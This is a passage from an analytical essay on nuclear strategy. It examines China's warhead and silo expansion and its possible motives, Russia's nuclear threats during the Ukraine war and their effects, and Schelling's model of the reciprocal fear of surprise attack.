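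The United States could gain all of these benefits without winning a crisis. After reading Green's book, Castillo thought that the United States might have escaped complete destruction in a war with the Soviet Union, but not grave damage, and that this probably gave it only a small bargaining advantage. Green believes the United States came close to escaping the stalemate but never did. He replies to Castillo that a rival might still back down if both sides thought Washington could be tempted to strike first, but that nobody can know in advance how much superiority this would take.

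## What China's nuclear expansion shows

For most of its nuclear history, China stayed out of the superpowers' arms race. It tested its first bomb in 1964, but by 2019 it had only about 290 warheads, and most of its nuclear missiles lacked the range to reach the American mainland. It now has about 620 warheads. The case is useful because the same government accepted great nuclear inferiority for decades and then began to reduce it quickly. But as David Logan notes in CSIS's *China's Expanding Nuclear Capabilities*, Chinese officials have never announced their reasons. Outsiders have to infer them from speeches, military writings and satellite photographs.

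### A small force that might survive

China decided to build nuclear weapons in 1955, after what its leaders saw as American nuclear threats during the Korean War and over Taiwan. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, the leaders wanted to resist nuclear blackmail and thought that a few weapons would be enough. Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large". A year later, Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany.

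China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it stored its warheads apart from its missiles. The DF-5, its first missile able to reach the continental United States, entered service only in 1981. Zhang argues that Chinese leaders built their 1980s force against the Soviet Union and stopped expanding it once it could strike back at Soviet cities. That force could hardly retaliate against the United States, which was then nearly an ally.

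*China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010) described China's aim as deterring attack by threatening unacceptable damage in return. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control scholar, thinks China settled for less and relied on an attacker's doubt about whether it could destroy every Chinese missile. Wu's modelling suggests that an American first strike in 2000 would have had a good chance of disarming China, and that even in 2010 China could not count on landing a single warhead in reply.

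If Wu is right, China behaved much as Waltz recommended, since Waltz thought the possibility of retaliation was enough to deter an attack. Jervis and Glaser set a higher standard, requiring a force that would certainly survive an attack. In *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, Ellis (2025) treats the build-up as a serious problem for Washington but writes that China's earlier posture looked purely defensive.

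### What China has added

The Pentagon has published these estimates of China's stockpile in its annual reports to Congress:

| Year of report | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Low 200s | Over 400 | Over 500 | Over 600 | Low 600s |

Part of the early jump may come from a low starting estimate, since outside researchers already counted about 290 warheads in 2019. The latest report, from December 2025, put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and noted slower production. The previous pace was about 100 warheads a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China would have to add between 76 and 95 a year to reach that number from 620 at the beginning of 2026, so the forecast depends on production recovering most of its old speed.

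The independent estimate of 620 warheads comes from the Federation of American Scientists. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, its researchers Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) say they cannot reproduce the Pentagon's total from the missiles they can observe. They have to assign up to 160 warheads to new silos. American forecasts have also failed before. In 1984, the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994.

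The most visible change is the 320 silos China has built since 2020 in three desert fields, with 120 near Yumen, 110 near Hami and 90 near Yulin. China is also increasing the number of silos for its older DF-5 missiles from 18 to 48. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of the desert silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, could not find enough evidence of this in commercial satellite images, though the Pentagon may be relying on spies or intercepted communications.

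China has six missile submarines, which are noisy by American and Russian standards. Their newest missile, the JL-3, can reach the northwestern United States from northern Chinese waters but not from the South China Sea, where the submarines are based. The Pentagon describes their patrols as "near-continuous", but on 8 March 2026 satellite images showed all six in port or at the shipyard. China has also given a nuclear role to perhaps 20 H-6N bombers, which lack intercontinental range.

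China's early-warning system may matter more than its bombers. The Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes, and that ground radars can probably confirm the alert. The missile would take about half an hour to arrive, so China could launch its own missiles first, and the Pentagon believes it is preparing to do so. Kristensen and colleagues caution that the same equipment would also help China disperse its forces in a crisis, and that China still stores nearly all its warheads away from their launchers.

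The Chinese government insists that its policy is unchanged. In a November 2025 white paper, it repeated its promise of no first use and said it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security". In April 2026, it told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it keeps a "moderate" alert level and would raise it under nuclear threat. Since China has never defined that minimum level, these statements are compatible with an arsenal of 300 warheads or 1,500.

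### Protecting the ability to retaliate

The most common explanation is that Chinese leaders stopped trusting their small force to survive. In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023) studied Chinese-language debates and found a security dilemma involving both nuclear and conventional weapons. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe. For example, if the United States put accurate conventional missiles in Asia to defend its allies, Chinese planners would have to assume that it could also fire them at China's nuclear launchers. American missile defences could then stop the few Chinese weapons that survived.

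A simple calculation shows how more silos help. Suppose every silo holds one single-warhead missile and American defences can stop ten warheads:

| | 18 silos | 368 silos |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles left after an attack that destroys 90% | About 2 | About 37 |
| Warheads that then get past the defences | 0 | About 27 |
| Missiles left after an attack that destroys 99% | Fewer than 1 | About 4 |
| Warheads that then get past the defences | 0 | 0 |

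The attacker would also have to use far more weapons. At two warheads per silo, it would need 736, or over two-fifths of the 1,670 strategic warheads the United States has deployed. Kristensen and colleagues add that American conventional cruise missiles cannot reach the desert silo fields.

This motive fits nuclear revolution theory as Jervis and Glaser understood it, which holds that a state without a secure second-strike capability should get one. It also gives some support to critics such as Green, Lieber and Press, because if China needed hundreds of silos to feel secure half a century after its first test, stalemate is harder to reach than the theory's simpler versions imply.

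Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that survivability was the main reason for the expansion. American forces improved gradually, and China did not rush to expand when Ronald Reagan announced a vast missile defence programme in 1983 or when George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Building silos is also a worse answer to missile defence than building missiles that can evade it. Senior Chinese experts had been saying that the existing deterrent was largely credible, and many still do not understand the military case for the build-up. Beijing would also have had good reason to say so if Washington had forced it to expand, but state media dismissed the silos as windmills.

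Zhang's history answers the first objection fairly well. China's main adversary in 1983 was the Soviet Union, and Beijing began to see the United States as its main adversary only after 2011. Zhang dates the decision on the new force's size to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. On missile defence, Zhao accepts that silos help against a disarming strike, and China has also worked on evading defences. In 2021 it tested a glider that flew around the world before descending towards its target.

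The fact that the expansion surprised Chinese experts is harder to dismiss. It also weakens the evidence that Xi had a strategic motive, because he has sidelined many of the specialists whose writings foreign scholars study. Those specialists' worries about American weapons show that a strategic case for expansion existed, but not that it persuaded Xi.

### Earning respect

Zhao argues that China is expanding its arsenal because Xi expects a larger one to make the United States treat China with more restraint, including in disputes that have nothing to do with nuclear war. In 2016, Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's status as a great power. In March 2021, as relations with Washington worsened, he told the military to "accelerate" its work on strategic deterrence. Zhao cites a Wall Street Journal report in which someone close to Xi said that nuclear inferiority could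 only bring more American pressure.

The idea has a long history in China. In 1964, Mao could have delayed the first test until China was closer to having usable weapons, which would have shortened the period when an enemy might attack the programme. He went ahead because the main purpose of the bomb was to "scare people". More recently, the nuclear expert Li Bin has argued that American leaders behave more aggressively when they believe they have superiority over China. His argument is close to Kroenig's theory as seen from the weaker side.

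If Zhao is right, the expansion shows that Xi believes the nuclear balance affects political behaviour, but not that he wants to be ahead. Xi and senior officers talk about "asymmetric" means of offsetting American power, and a professor at the Rocket Force's command college wrote that China could make a strong enemy hesitate without equal numbers. China therefore seems less concerned with matching totals than the United States was under essential equivalence. Some American commanders have said that China seeks parity, but Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the present expansion will produce it. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile.

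Xi's public instructions are well documented, but Zhao has to infer the belief behind them. The remark in the Wall Street Journal is anonymous and second-hand. Zhao also finds that Chinese officials have never explained how more warheads would discourage export controls or criticism of China's political system. Nuclear weapons did not protect the Soviet Union from sanctions or political pressure.

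It is also unclear whether the policy is working. The Pentagon's 2025 report was milder in tone than earlier editions and praised Donald Trump's efforts to stabilise relations. Chinese leaders might take this as a sign of respect. But Trump has other reasons to want calm, and the build-up has led many American strategists to call for a larger American arsenal.

### A shield for war over Taiwan

China might instead want to deter American nuclear use during a conventional war. If China's ability to retaliate against American cities were certain, Washington would have more reason to avoid using nuclear weapons to save Taiwan, and the outcome would depend more on ships, aircraft and conventional missiles. This reasoning, known as the stability-instability paradox, fits nuclear revolution theory because China would need only mutual vulnerability, not superiority.

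Some of China's new weapons suit a regional war better than retaliation against the American mainland. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile with a range of roughly 4,000 kilometres that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 100 nuclear warheads. The Pentagon thinks that China is probably developing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons and that the DF-26 would suit them. Zhao reports that Chinese strategists fear an American attack with a few low-yield nuclear weapons, to which destroying American cities would be a wildly disproportionate response. A force built to respond with similar weapons would still be mainly a deterrent. A larger force meant to frighten Washington out of the war by threatening to use nuclear weapons first would look more like a bid for regional nuclear advantage.

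The evidence that China is deliberately building a nuclear shield for a conventional attack is circumstantial. Xi has told the military to be ready for a war over Taiwan by 2027, but Chinese sources rarely discuss using the nuclear force this way. The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* (2023) found little sign that China was integrating its nuclear and conventional planning more closely. *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development* (Logan and Saunders, 2023) compared six possible explanations and found some support for a shield and for prestige, but considered a stronger second strike a key motive. A secure second strike would also work as a shield, whether or not Chinese leaders built it for that purpose.

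### The military's freer hand

Mao and Deng Xiaoping told the armed forces to keep the arsenal modest. Xi removed that restraint, and in December 2015 he made the missile force a full military service, the Rocket Force. Zhao thinks officers and arms manufacturers have since had wide freedom to propose programmes, while experts who might have objected have learned to keep quiet. Because Xi's instructions are usually general and disloyalty is dangerous, officials have good reason to do more than he asks.

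Momentum could explain why China is building more of its noisy submarines and giving nuclear missiles to bombers with limited range. It could also explain some of the waste. American intelligence found that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly, and Xi has since purged the Rocket Force's leadership. But momentum explains the mix of weapons better than the decision to expand, which almost certainly required Xi's approval.

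Bureaucratic momentum, as an explanation for China's expansion, supports neither theory directly. Defenders of nuclear revolution theory could blame any excess weapons on the military, as with the superpowers. That would keep the Chinese case from counting against the theory, but the case would then provide no evidence for it.

### Why the numbers fit several explanations

Under both theories, China should benefit from the warheads it has added so far. In the earlier example, where damage stops rising at 300 warheads, American resolve would be about 39% if 10 Chinese warheads could reach the United States after an American first strike, 9% if 50 could, and 1.5% if 300 could. The theories differ only on whether American resolve would keep falling beyond 300 warheads, as Kroenig expects.

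China is probably still on the steep part of this curve. It has 620 warheads, but some are for regional missiles, many might not survive an attack, and missile defences might stop others. Outsiders also can't easily tell when China has built more than it needs. In the silo example, 368 silos are plenty if an attack destroys 90% of them but too few if it destroys 99%. A cautious Chinese planner would prepare for losses closer to 99%, especially if artificial intelligence might help the United States find mobile launchers.

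China's future choices could tell us more:

| Choice | Would suggest a search for secure retaliation | Would suggest a search for nuclear advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Total warheads | Growth levels off well below the American total | Growth continues to parity or beyond |
| Response if Washington limits missile defence and counterforce | China slows down or accepts limits | China keeps building at the same pace |
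| Long-range forces | Quieter submarines and more mobile missiles | Weapons for destroying American silos and submarines |
| Regional forces | A few small weapons for replying in kind | Many such weapons, with training for first use |

The second row is probably the best test. Zhang predicts that the size of China's force will depend heavily on which defences and counterforce weapons Washington builds. If Washington bought fewer of them and China kept expanding, that would count against the prediction. A change in American doctrine alone would not test it, because Chinese planners would still see the weapons.

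Plutonium production would give early warning of a much larger force. Kristensen and colleagues think existing stocks could supply about 1,000 warheads. By some estimates, two new reactors at Xiapu could produce over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, though China says they are for civilian use. Zhang thinks fissile material limits China less than people often assume.

These signs would still be ambiguous. A move to parity, for example, might reflect a wish for status or the military's desire for more weapons. The recent slowdown in production might mean that China is close to the force it wants, short of material or busy repairing silos.

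### Whether a stronger China acts more boldly

China often confronted stronger powers when it had few or no nuclear weapons, which counts against the idea that nuclear inferiority makes a state cautious. It fought the United States in Korea before it had any nuclear weapons, shelled islands held by Taiwan in the 1950s, ambushed Soviet troops in 1969 and invaded Vietnam, a Soviet ally, in 1979. In 1995 and 1996, it fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. But these actions were limited, and fear of a Soviet attack helped persuade China to negotiate in 1969. Inferiority may have affected how far China would go more than whether it would start a fight.

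China's recent conduct is more assertive in some respects. On 29 December 2025, it began a military exercise around Taiwan called "Justice Mission 2025" (Erickson, 2025, *The Pentagon's New China Report*). The Pentagon describes such drills as part of a campaign to force Taiwan to capitulate (The Washington Times, 2025). China also displays its nuclear forces more openly. In September 2024, it fired an unarmed intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980, after notifying the United States but not Japan or the Philippines. At a parade a year later, it showed a bomber-launched nuclear missile for the first time.

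The timing makes it hard to attribute the change to the new warheads. China was already putting military equipment on artificial islands in the South China Sea in the mid-2010s, before it began work on the desert silos. Its interest in nuclear threats is older. Zhao cites Chinese military writings disclosed in the mid-2000s that discuss threatening to use nuclear weapons in response to a major conventional attack, despite China's promise of no first use.

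The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that China might act more aggressively around Taiwan if it could match American nuclear forces, which would take a much larger arsenal than it has today. China's conventional forces near Taiwan have also been growing fast, and Zhao reports that this has made Chinese strategists more confident of winning without nuclear threats. If China does become bolder, the cause could therefore be its new ships and missiles, in which case it would have become bolder even with 290 warheads.

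## What Russian nuclear threats during the Ukraine war show

Russia already has a nuclear arsenal about as large as the one some American commanders think China wants, and it has fought a conventional war in Ukraine since February 2022. Vladimir Putin and other Russian officials have repeatedly hinted that they might use nuclear weapons. The war involves three attempts at coercion. Russia tried to deter NATO countries from joining the war and arming Ukraine. NATO tried to deter Russia from attacking its members or using nuclear weapons. Russia also tried to compel Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, to give in.

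### The record since 2022

Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion and December 2024, according to Perkovich (2026). Researchers in Berlin and Prague coded over 400 nuclear-related statements and actions by both sides up to January 2025. Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025) explains that most of the Russian ones served more to make nuclear war seem hard to control than to threaten it explicitly. Few would meet Downes and Glaser's strict definition of a compellent threat.

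Lavikainen, of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, thinks the implicit threats were mainly meant to keep NATO from intervening. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* puts more weight on a second aim, limiting the quantity, quality and use of Western weapons. The fullest accounts of the main episodes are Stein's *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), Allison's *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* (2025) and Podvig's *The limits of nuclear threats* (2026).

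| Date | Russian signal | Apparent aim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Putin warns outsiders of unprecedented consequences and raises the readiness of nuclear forces | Keep NATO out | No NATO troops or no-fly zone, but Western arms reach Ukraine |
| September–October 2022 | Putin pledges to defend annexed regions by all available means | Stop Ukraine's advance | Russia loses the city of Kherson and uses no nuclear weapons |
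| 2023 | Russia deploys tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus | Slow arms deliveries | Allies send tanks and longer-range missiles and promise F-16 fighters |
| February–August 2024 | Putin warns that sending Western troops could lead to nuclear war; Russia and Belarus exercise tactical nuclear forces | Keep Western troops out and limit strikes on Russia | No Western combat force; Washington allows strikes just inside Russia; Ukraine invades the Kursk region |
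| September–November 2024 | Putin revises nuclear doctrine and fires an Oreshnik missile at the city of Dnipro | Stop long-range strikes with Western missiles | Washington lifts its ban and the strikes go ahead |
| July–October 2025 | Dmitry Medvedev threatens Donald Trump; Putin announces tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo | Discourage American pressure on Russia | Trump says he has moved two submarines closer to Russia, and later loses patience with Putin |
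| October–November 2026 | The Kremlin threatens to use its whole arsenal to defend Kaliningrad; Medvedev says Ukraine and NATO have already given Russia grounds for nuclear use | Protect Kaliningrad and stop Ukrainian strikes | Ukraine has not given way |

Russia did much less with its weapons than its officials' statements suggested. The higher readiness that Putin ordered three days after the invasion turned out to be extra staff at command centres, and Russia kept control of the weapons it sent to Belarus. Stein called this a weak approximation of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", because Putin never gave up any control. The Oreshnik strike was also carefully limited. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, but Russia used a conventional one and notified Washington beforehand.

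The doctrine change was also mostly rhetorical. Russia's 2020 policy allowed it to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons only if the state's existence was at risk. Under the November 2024 version, a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity is enough, and an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support counts as a joint attack by both. Read literally, this could cover Ukraine's use of American missiles. Allison thinks Russia probably revised the policy to discourage Western governments from building up Ukraine's missile stocks, since a government has little reason to commit itself publicly to a decision as momentous as using nuclear weapons.

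The latest threats follow the same pattern. Western governments now react less strongly than they did in 2022, according to ForUA's *Ядерний шантаж РФ втрачає силу* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article. On 23 November 2026, Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). He also wrote that Russia had not yet seen a "direct necessity" for one. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War think such talk is meant to make Western governments restrain Ukraine's drone and missile attacks, according to *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026).

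Three days later, the Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyansky accused NATO of rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war". Yet the American envoy Jared Kushner had just said Putin had assured US negotiators that he did not intend to use nuclear weapons (Lemon (2026), in *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO*).

### The alarm of autumn 2022

Western officials were most worried when Russia was losing. In September 2022, Ukrainian troops broke through near Kharkiv and were pushing Russian forces back around Kherson in the south. As Russia annexed the regions it partly held, American intelligence overheard senior Russian commanders discussing when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon. Putin reportedly took no part in the conversation. Russia's defence minister accused Ukraine of preparing a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Some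 Russian generals may have believed the accusation.

Washington responded with both warnings and reassurance. CIA director William Burns told his Russian counterpart that nuclear use would have serious consequences. The two countries' top generals, Mark Milley and Valery Gerasimov, discussed when Russian doctrine allowed nuclear use. International inspectors went to Ukraine and found no evidence of a dirty bomb. American officials also disclosed that they planned to respond to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon with conventional forces, which Stein describes as a reversal of long-standing policy. On 27 October, Putin said there was no point in using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, "neither political nor military".

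In November, Russian troops left the city of Kherson, which Russia had annexed only weeks earlier. The withdrawal is probably the clearest failure of a Russian threat in the war, because Putin had promised to defend specific territory by all available means and then lost some of it. Podvig thinks the annexation was an attempt to make losing this land look like a threat to Russia's existence, and that it failed because most of the world, including Russia's allies, did not recognise it. But nobody outside Moscow knows whether Russia seriously considered using nuclear weapons, or how close it came to doing so.

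### Keeping NATO out of the fighting

Russia most wanted NATO to stay out of the fighting, and no member has openly sent troops to fight. On the eve of the invasion, Joe Biden said that American forces would not defend Ukraine because of the risk of nuclear war. He later refused to enforce a no-fly zone, which could have led American and Russian pilots to shoot at each other. Biden had decided much of this before Putin issued his warning, so Russia's arsenal probably mattered more than its threats. The superpowers had also avoided direct combat throughout the Cold War, following what the political scientist Alexander George called the "basic rule of prudence".

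Nuclear revolution theory and Kroenig's theory both predict this outcome. Russia and the United States had roughly equal long-range forces throughout the war, and neither could disarm the other. The side that cared more about Ukraine should therefore have been willing to run the greater risk. *Weaponizing Risk* (Echevarria 2025) similarly argues that Russia deterred NATO at the start of the war, rather than NATO deterring itself, and that Russia's stronger interest in Ukraine made its deterrence more effective. Podvig doubts that the stakes were existential for Russia, because it could always avoid defeat by stopping the war and withdrawing. But the argument only requires Russia's stakes to be larger than America's, and they evidently were.

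Russia has a large lead in tactical nuclear weapons. In June 2024, Putin called Europeans "more or less defenceless" against a strike and doubted that Washington would risk a strategic nuclear exchange for them. If this kind of superiority gave Russia leverage, European governments should have been more timid than the American one, but some were bolder. Britain sent Storm Shadow cruise missiles in May 2023, nearly a year before Ukraine first used the longer-range version of the American ATACMS missile against Crimea. Many European NATO members also supported sending F-16s before Washington did. But Germany, which has no nuclear weapons of its own, refused to send its Taurus missiles.

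Kroenig's theory also suggests that the United States should have been bolder than Britain, whose arsenal is far smaller. It was not, but this is only weak evidence against the theory, because Britain could count on American protection and the United States would have had to do most of the fighting in a wider war.

### Arming Ukraine in small steps

Stein calls the American approach to military aid "learning by doing". Washington sent a new kind of weapon, waited to see how Russia reacted, and went further if nothing happened. It first sent Javelin anti-tank missiles and Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, then HIMARS rocket launchers, and later armoured vehicles, Patriot air defences and tanks. According to Allison, American officials asked whether Ukraine needed a weapon, whether it could use it, whether the United States had it to give, and how Russia would respond.

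Powell's formula for resolve helps explain why small steps worked. Suppose a nuclear disaster would do Russia 1,000 units of harm, a NATO army in Ukraine would do 100, and each new type of Western weapon would do 5. Ignoring any gains, Russia would accept up to a 10% risk of disaster to keep the army out, but only a 0.5% risk to stop one type of weapon. Twenty new types would harm Russia as much as the army, but it never has to decide about all twenty at once. Russian commentators understood the method, and one of them, Sergei Markov, described the Americans as cutting Russia's big red lines into dozens of thin threads and crossing them bit by bit.

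Stein concludes that American aid grew despite the nuclear danger, but that the danger limited its scope and pace. She bases this on conversations with officials and acknowledges that nobody can know what Washington would otherwise have sent. Shortages and training time would have slowed deliveries anyway. The refusal to send missiles that could reach far into Russia is better evidence, since Stein attributes it to caution rather than a lack of supplies. Washington did not allow strikes far into Russia until the autumn of 2024, after North Korean troops had joined the war on Russia's side.

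Trump's motives after he returned to office in January 2025 are harder to determine. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* argues that Moscow tried the same intimidation on him and that he delayed major weapons deliveries and sanctions until he lost patience that October. But Trump also thought restraint would help him get a peace deal, so he might have waited even without nuclear threats.

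### Whether the West was too cautious

Many writers think that Western governments let Russia frighten them too much. Allison judges that American policy was overcautious from early 2023 at the latest, and that slow deliveries allowed Russia to turn the war into one of attrition. Idarand (2025) writes in *For as Long as It Works* that Western caution is doing Ukraine great harm. Schneider, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that allies and adversaries have learned from American choices that nuclear threats can deter Washington. Perkovich notes that other commentators fear that too little caution could lead both sides to blunder into nuclear war.

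The critics' best evidence comes from cases where Ukraine and its supporters ignored Russian warnings. Russian leaders had threatened that an attack on Crimea would "ignite judgment day", but Ukraine hit the peninsula so often that the Russian navy had to retreat from it. In August 2024, Ukrainian troops occupied part of the Kursk region, which is internationally recognised Russian territory, and Putin called his response an "anti-terrorist" operation. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said the whole idea of Russian red lines had crumbled.

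Stein had answered an earlier version of this criticism in 2023. She argued that the critics assumed they knew Putin's intentions, and noted that analysts had used similar reasoning in early 2022 to predict that he would not invade. Russia may also have held back partly because the West did. A run of safe steps is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of ten steps had carried a 5% risk of serious escalation, the West would still have had about a 60% chance of avoiding it in all ten. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat whom Stein quotes, warned that a government advancing in small steps probably won't know when it has crossed the line.

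The events of 2024 and 2025 strengthen Allison's argument that Washington could have moved faster after the first year. They are less useful for judging the first months of the war, because by 2024 each side had had two years to learn how the other reacted. The same missiles might have been more dangerous in March 2022.

### Why Russia has not escalated

Russia has suffered enormous losses without using a nuclear weapon or attacking the convoys that carry arms through NATO countries. Lemon cites Polish prosecutors who say three Russian missiles landed in Poland in November 2026, but Russia has avoided openly attacking NATO. NATO's deterrence therefore seems to have worked about as well as Russia's. Stein is cautious about this conclusion because there is no direct evidence of what Putin intended, and if he never wanted to escalate, NATO did not need to deter him.

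The United States mostly threatened conventional retaliation. In May 2024, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, claimed that Washington had told Moscow it would destroy all Russian positions in Ukraine if Russia exploded a nuclear weapon there, even if the explosion killed nobody. Allison notes that the threat could have been a bluff. If it was real, it depended on American conventional strength, though Washington would also have needed a nuclear deterrent to discourage Russia from escalating further.

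Russia also had to consider countries that had not joined the Western sanctions. The leaders of China and India spoke publicly against nuclear use in the autumn of 2022, and in November G20 leaders declared that even threatening it was "inadmissible". Podvig thinks this pressure put Russia on the defensive, and notes that its officials began to stress how restrictive their doctrine was. Even Sergey Karaganov, a Russian analyst who wants to restore fear of nuclear weapons by using them against a NATO country, wrote in 2024 that Moscow would first have to explain itself to the non-Western world. Neither theory includes this kind of diplomatic pressure, which has little to do with the number of warheads on either side.

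### Ukraine's refusal to give in

Russia could attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons without fearing nuclear retaliation from Kyiv. Even so, Ukraine refused to surrender, retook land that Russia had annexed and attacked inside Russia. Talks remained deadlocked over territory in late November 2026, according to The News International's *Kushner says Putin showed 'restraint' on nuclear weapons in Ukraine* (2026). This fits Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that nuclear states have rarely forced concessions from opponents that lack nuclear weapons.

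A simple calculation shows why Russia's huge nuclear advantage might achieve so little. Suppose Russia would gain 5 by winning the war and lose 10 by losing it, and a tactical nuclear weapon would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 15 = 3. If the harm to Russia from American conventional strikes and the loss of Chinese and Indian goodwill would exceed 3, Russia would be worse off using the weapon, and Ukraine has good reason to doubt the threat. More Russian warheads would not change this. Ukraine was also fighting for its survival as a state, so it had reason to resist even if it took the threat seriously.

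Ukraine is a limited test of compellence because Russia seldom explicitly told Kyiv to surrender or face a nuclear attack, and aimed most of its threats at Western governments. Ukraine's defiance is also little evidence against Kroenig's theory, which is about confrontations between nuclear-armed states. But that defiance is evidence against the broader belief that overwhelming nuclear superiority makes weaker countries obey.

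Russia's nuclear threats may have helped it hold land more than take it. In early 2023, American officials suggested that a major Ukrainian campaign to recover Crimea would be too dangerous, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken reportedly told experts that it would be a red line for Russia. Allison fears that other countries will also seize territory with conventional forces and then use nuclear threats to keep it. Russia's loss of Kherson suggests that this method is unreliable, though Ukraine never had the strength to test it in Crimea.

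### The strikes on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia and destroyed many strategic bombers, which are part of Russia's long-range nuclear forces. Allison calls it unprecedented for a non-nuclear state to damage a nuclear deterrent in this way. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, even though its doctrine, as Stein describes it, treats an attack on its nuclear forces as an existential threat.

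Ukraine could justify the attack by pointing out that the bombers had been launching missiles at its territory. A year earlier, its drones had hit two radar stations that warn Russia of incoming nuclear missiles. American officials were particularly concerned about those strikes, because the stations had played no part in the war and Moscow might have thought someone was trying to weaken its deterrent.

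Russia's restraint in June 2025 is only limited evidence of how a nuclear power reacts to attacks on its arsenal. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so it could retaliate against the United States as surely as before, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up the attack. In *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats*, Stulberg (2026) thinks that further strikes of this kind could be more dangerous. If Russian leaders came to fear that such strikes were making their nuclear forces steadily more vulnerable, they might decide that a preventive nuclear attack on Ukraine was worth the risk.

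## Whether a state that could be disarmed yields or escalates

Ukraine's drone strikes left most of Russia's nuclear forces intact. A state that thought a rival could destroy nearly all its nuclear weapons at once would face a harder choice. The formula for resolve suggests it should expect to lose a contest in risk-taking, since its rival has much less to fear from a war. It might therefore give way, but it might also use its weapons before it lost them.

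### What a threatened state can do

The least violent choice is to concede. Fanlo and Sukin think that vastly inferior states usually do so before a crisis starts, unless backing down would also threaten their existence. A state can also refuse and wait, trusting that its rival isn't sure enough of success to attack.

While it waits, a state that could be disarmed can make its force harder to destroy. It can disperse mobile launchers and send submarines to sea, which gives the rival more targets to find. It can adopt launch on warning, firing its missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before it arrives. It can also delegate authority to lower commanders to launch if they lose contact with the leadership. These measures all make a disarming attack less likely to succeed, but launch on warning and delegation also make a mistaken or unauthorised launch more likely.

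The state could instead use nuclear weapons. It could strike first with everything it has, hoping to destroy some of the rival's weapons before the rival launches them, or it could use only a few to shock the rival into stopping. Analysts usually discuss such limited use as an option for a state that is losing a conventional war. An article published by NATO (2023) attributes this strategy to Russia and argues that Moscow assumes a few nuclear strikes in Europe would probably not lead to an all-out exchange with the United States. A state that feared being disarmed might make the same assumption.

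Governments can both yield and escalate. Within about two weeks in 1969, China put its nuclear forces on alert and agreed to the talks that Moscow wanted.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A state may also attack because it thinks its rival is frightened enough to attack. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether such fears can reinforce each other. In its example, a man takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, or that the man thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and each further suspicion of this kind seems to add a reason to fire.

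Schelling found that suspicion does not build up in this way between two calculating players who both know the basic risks. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth $h$, suffering one is worth $-h$, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has a known probability $P$ of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If one side waits, it can expect $(1-P)-Ph$. If it attacks, it can expect $(1-P)h$. Attacking is better only if

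$$P > 1-h$$

With $h = 0.5$, the limit is 50%. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both choose to wait, and their fear of each other does not raise that chance. If one side's chance is 80%, the other attacks to forestall it, and the first side foresees this and attacks as well. Fear of attack therefore either makes no difference or makes war certain.

The result changes if the players act from nervousness or depend on an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake a seagull for an aircraft or an aircraft for a seagull, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A state that grows more worried about being attacked will accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to accept more false alarms too.

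Suppose two states, A and B, each raise their own risk of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point whenever the other's rises by one point. If A's risk first goes up by one point, the reactions add to it until the total increases level off at about 1.33 points for A and 0.67 for B. If each state reacted to a one-point rise by raising its own risk more than one point, nothing in the model would stop the increase.

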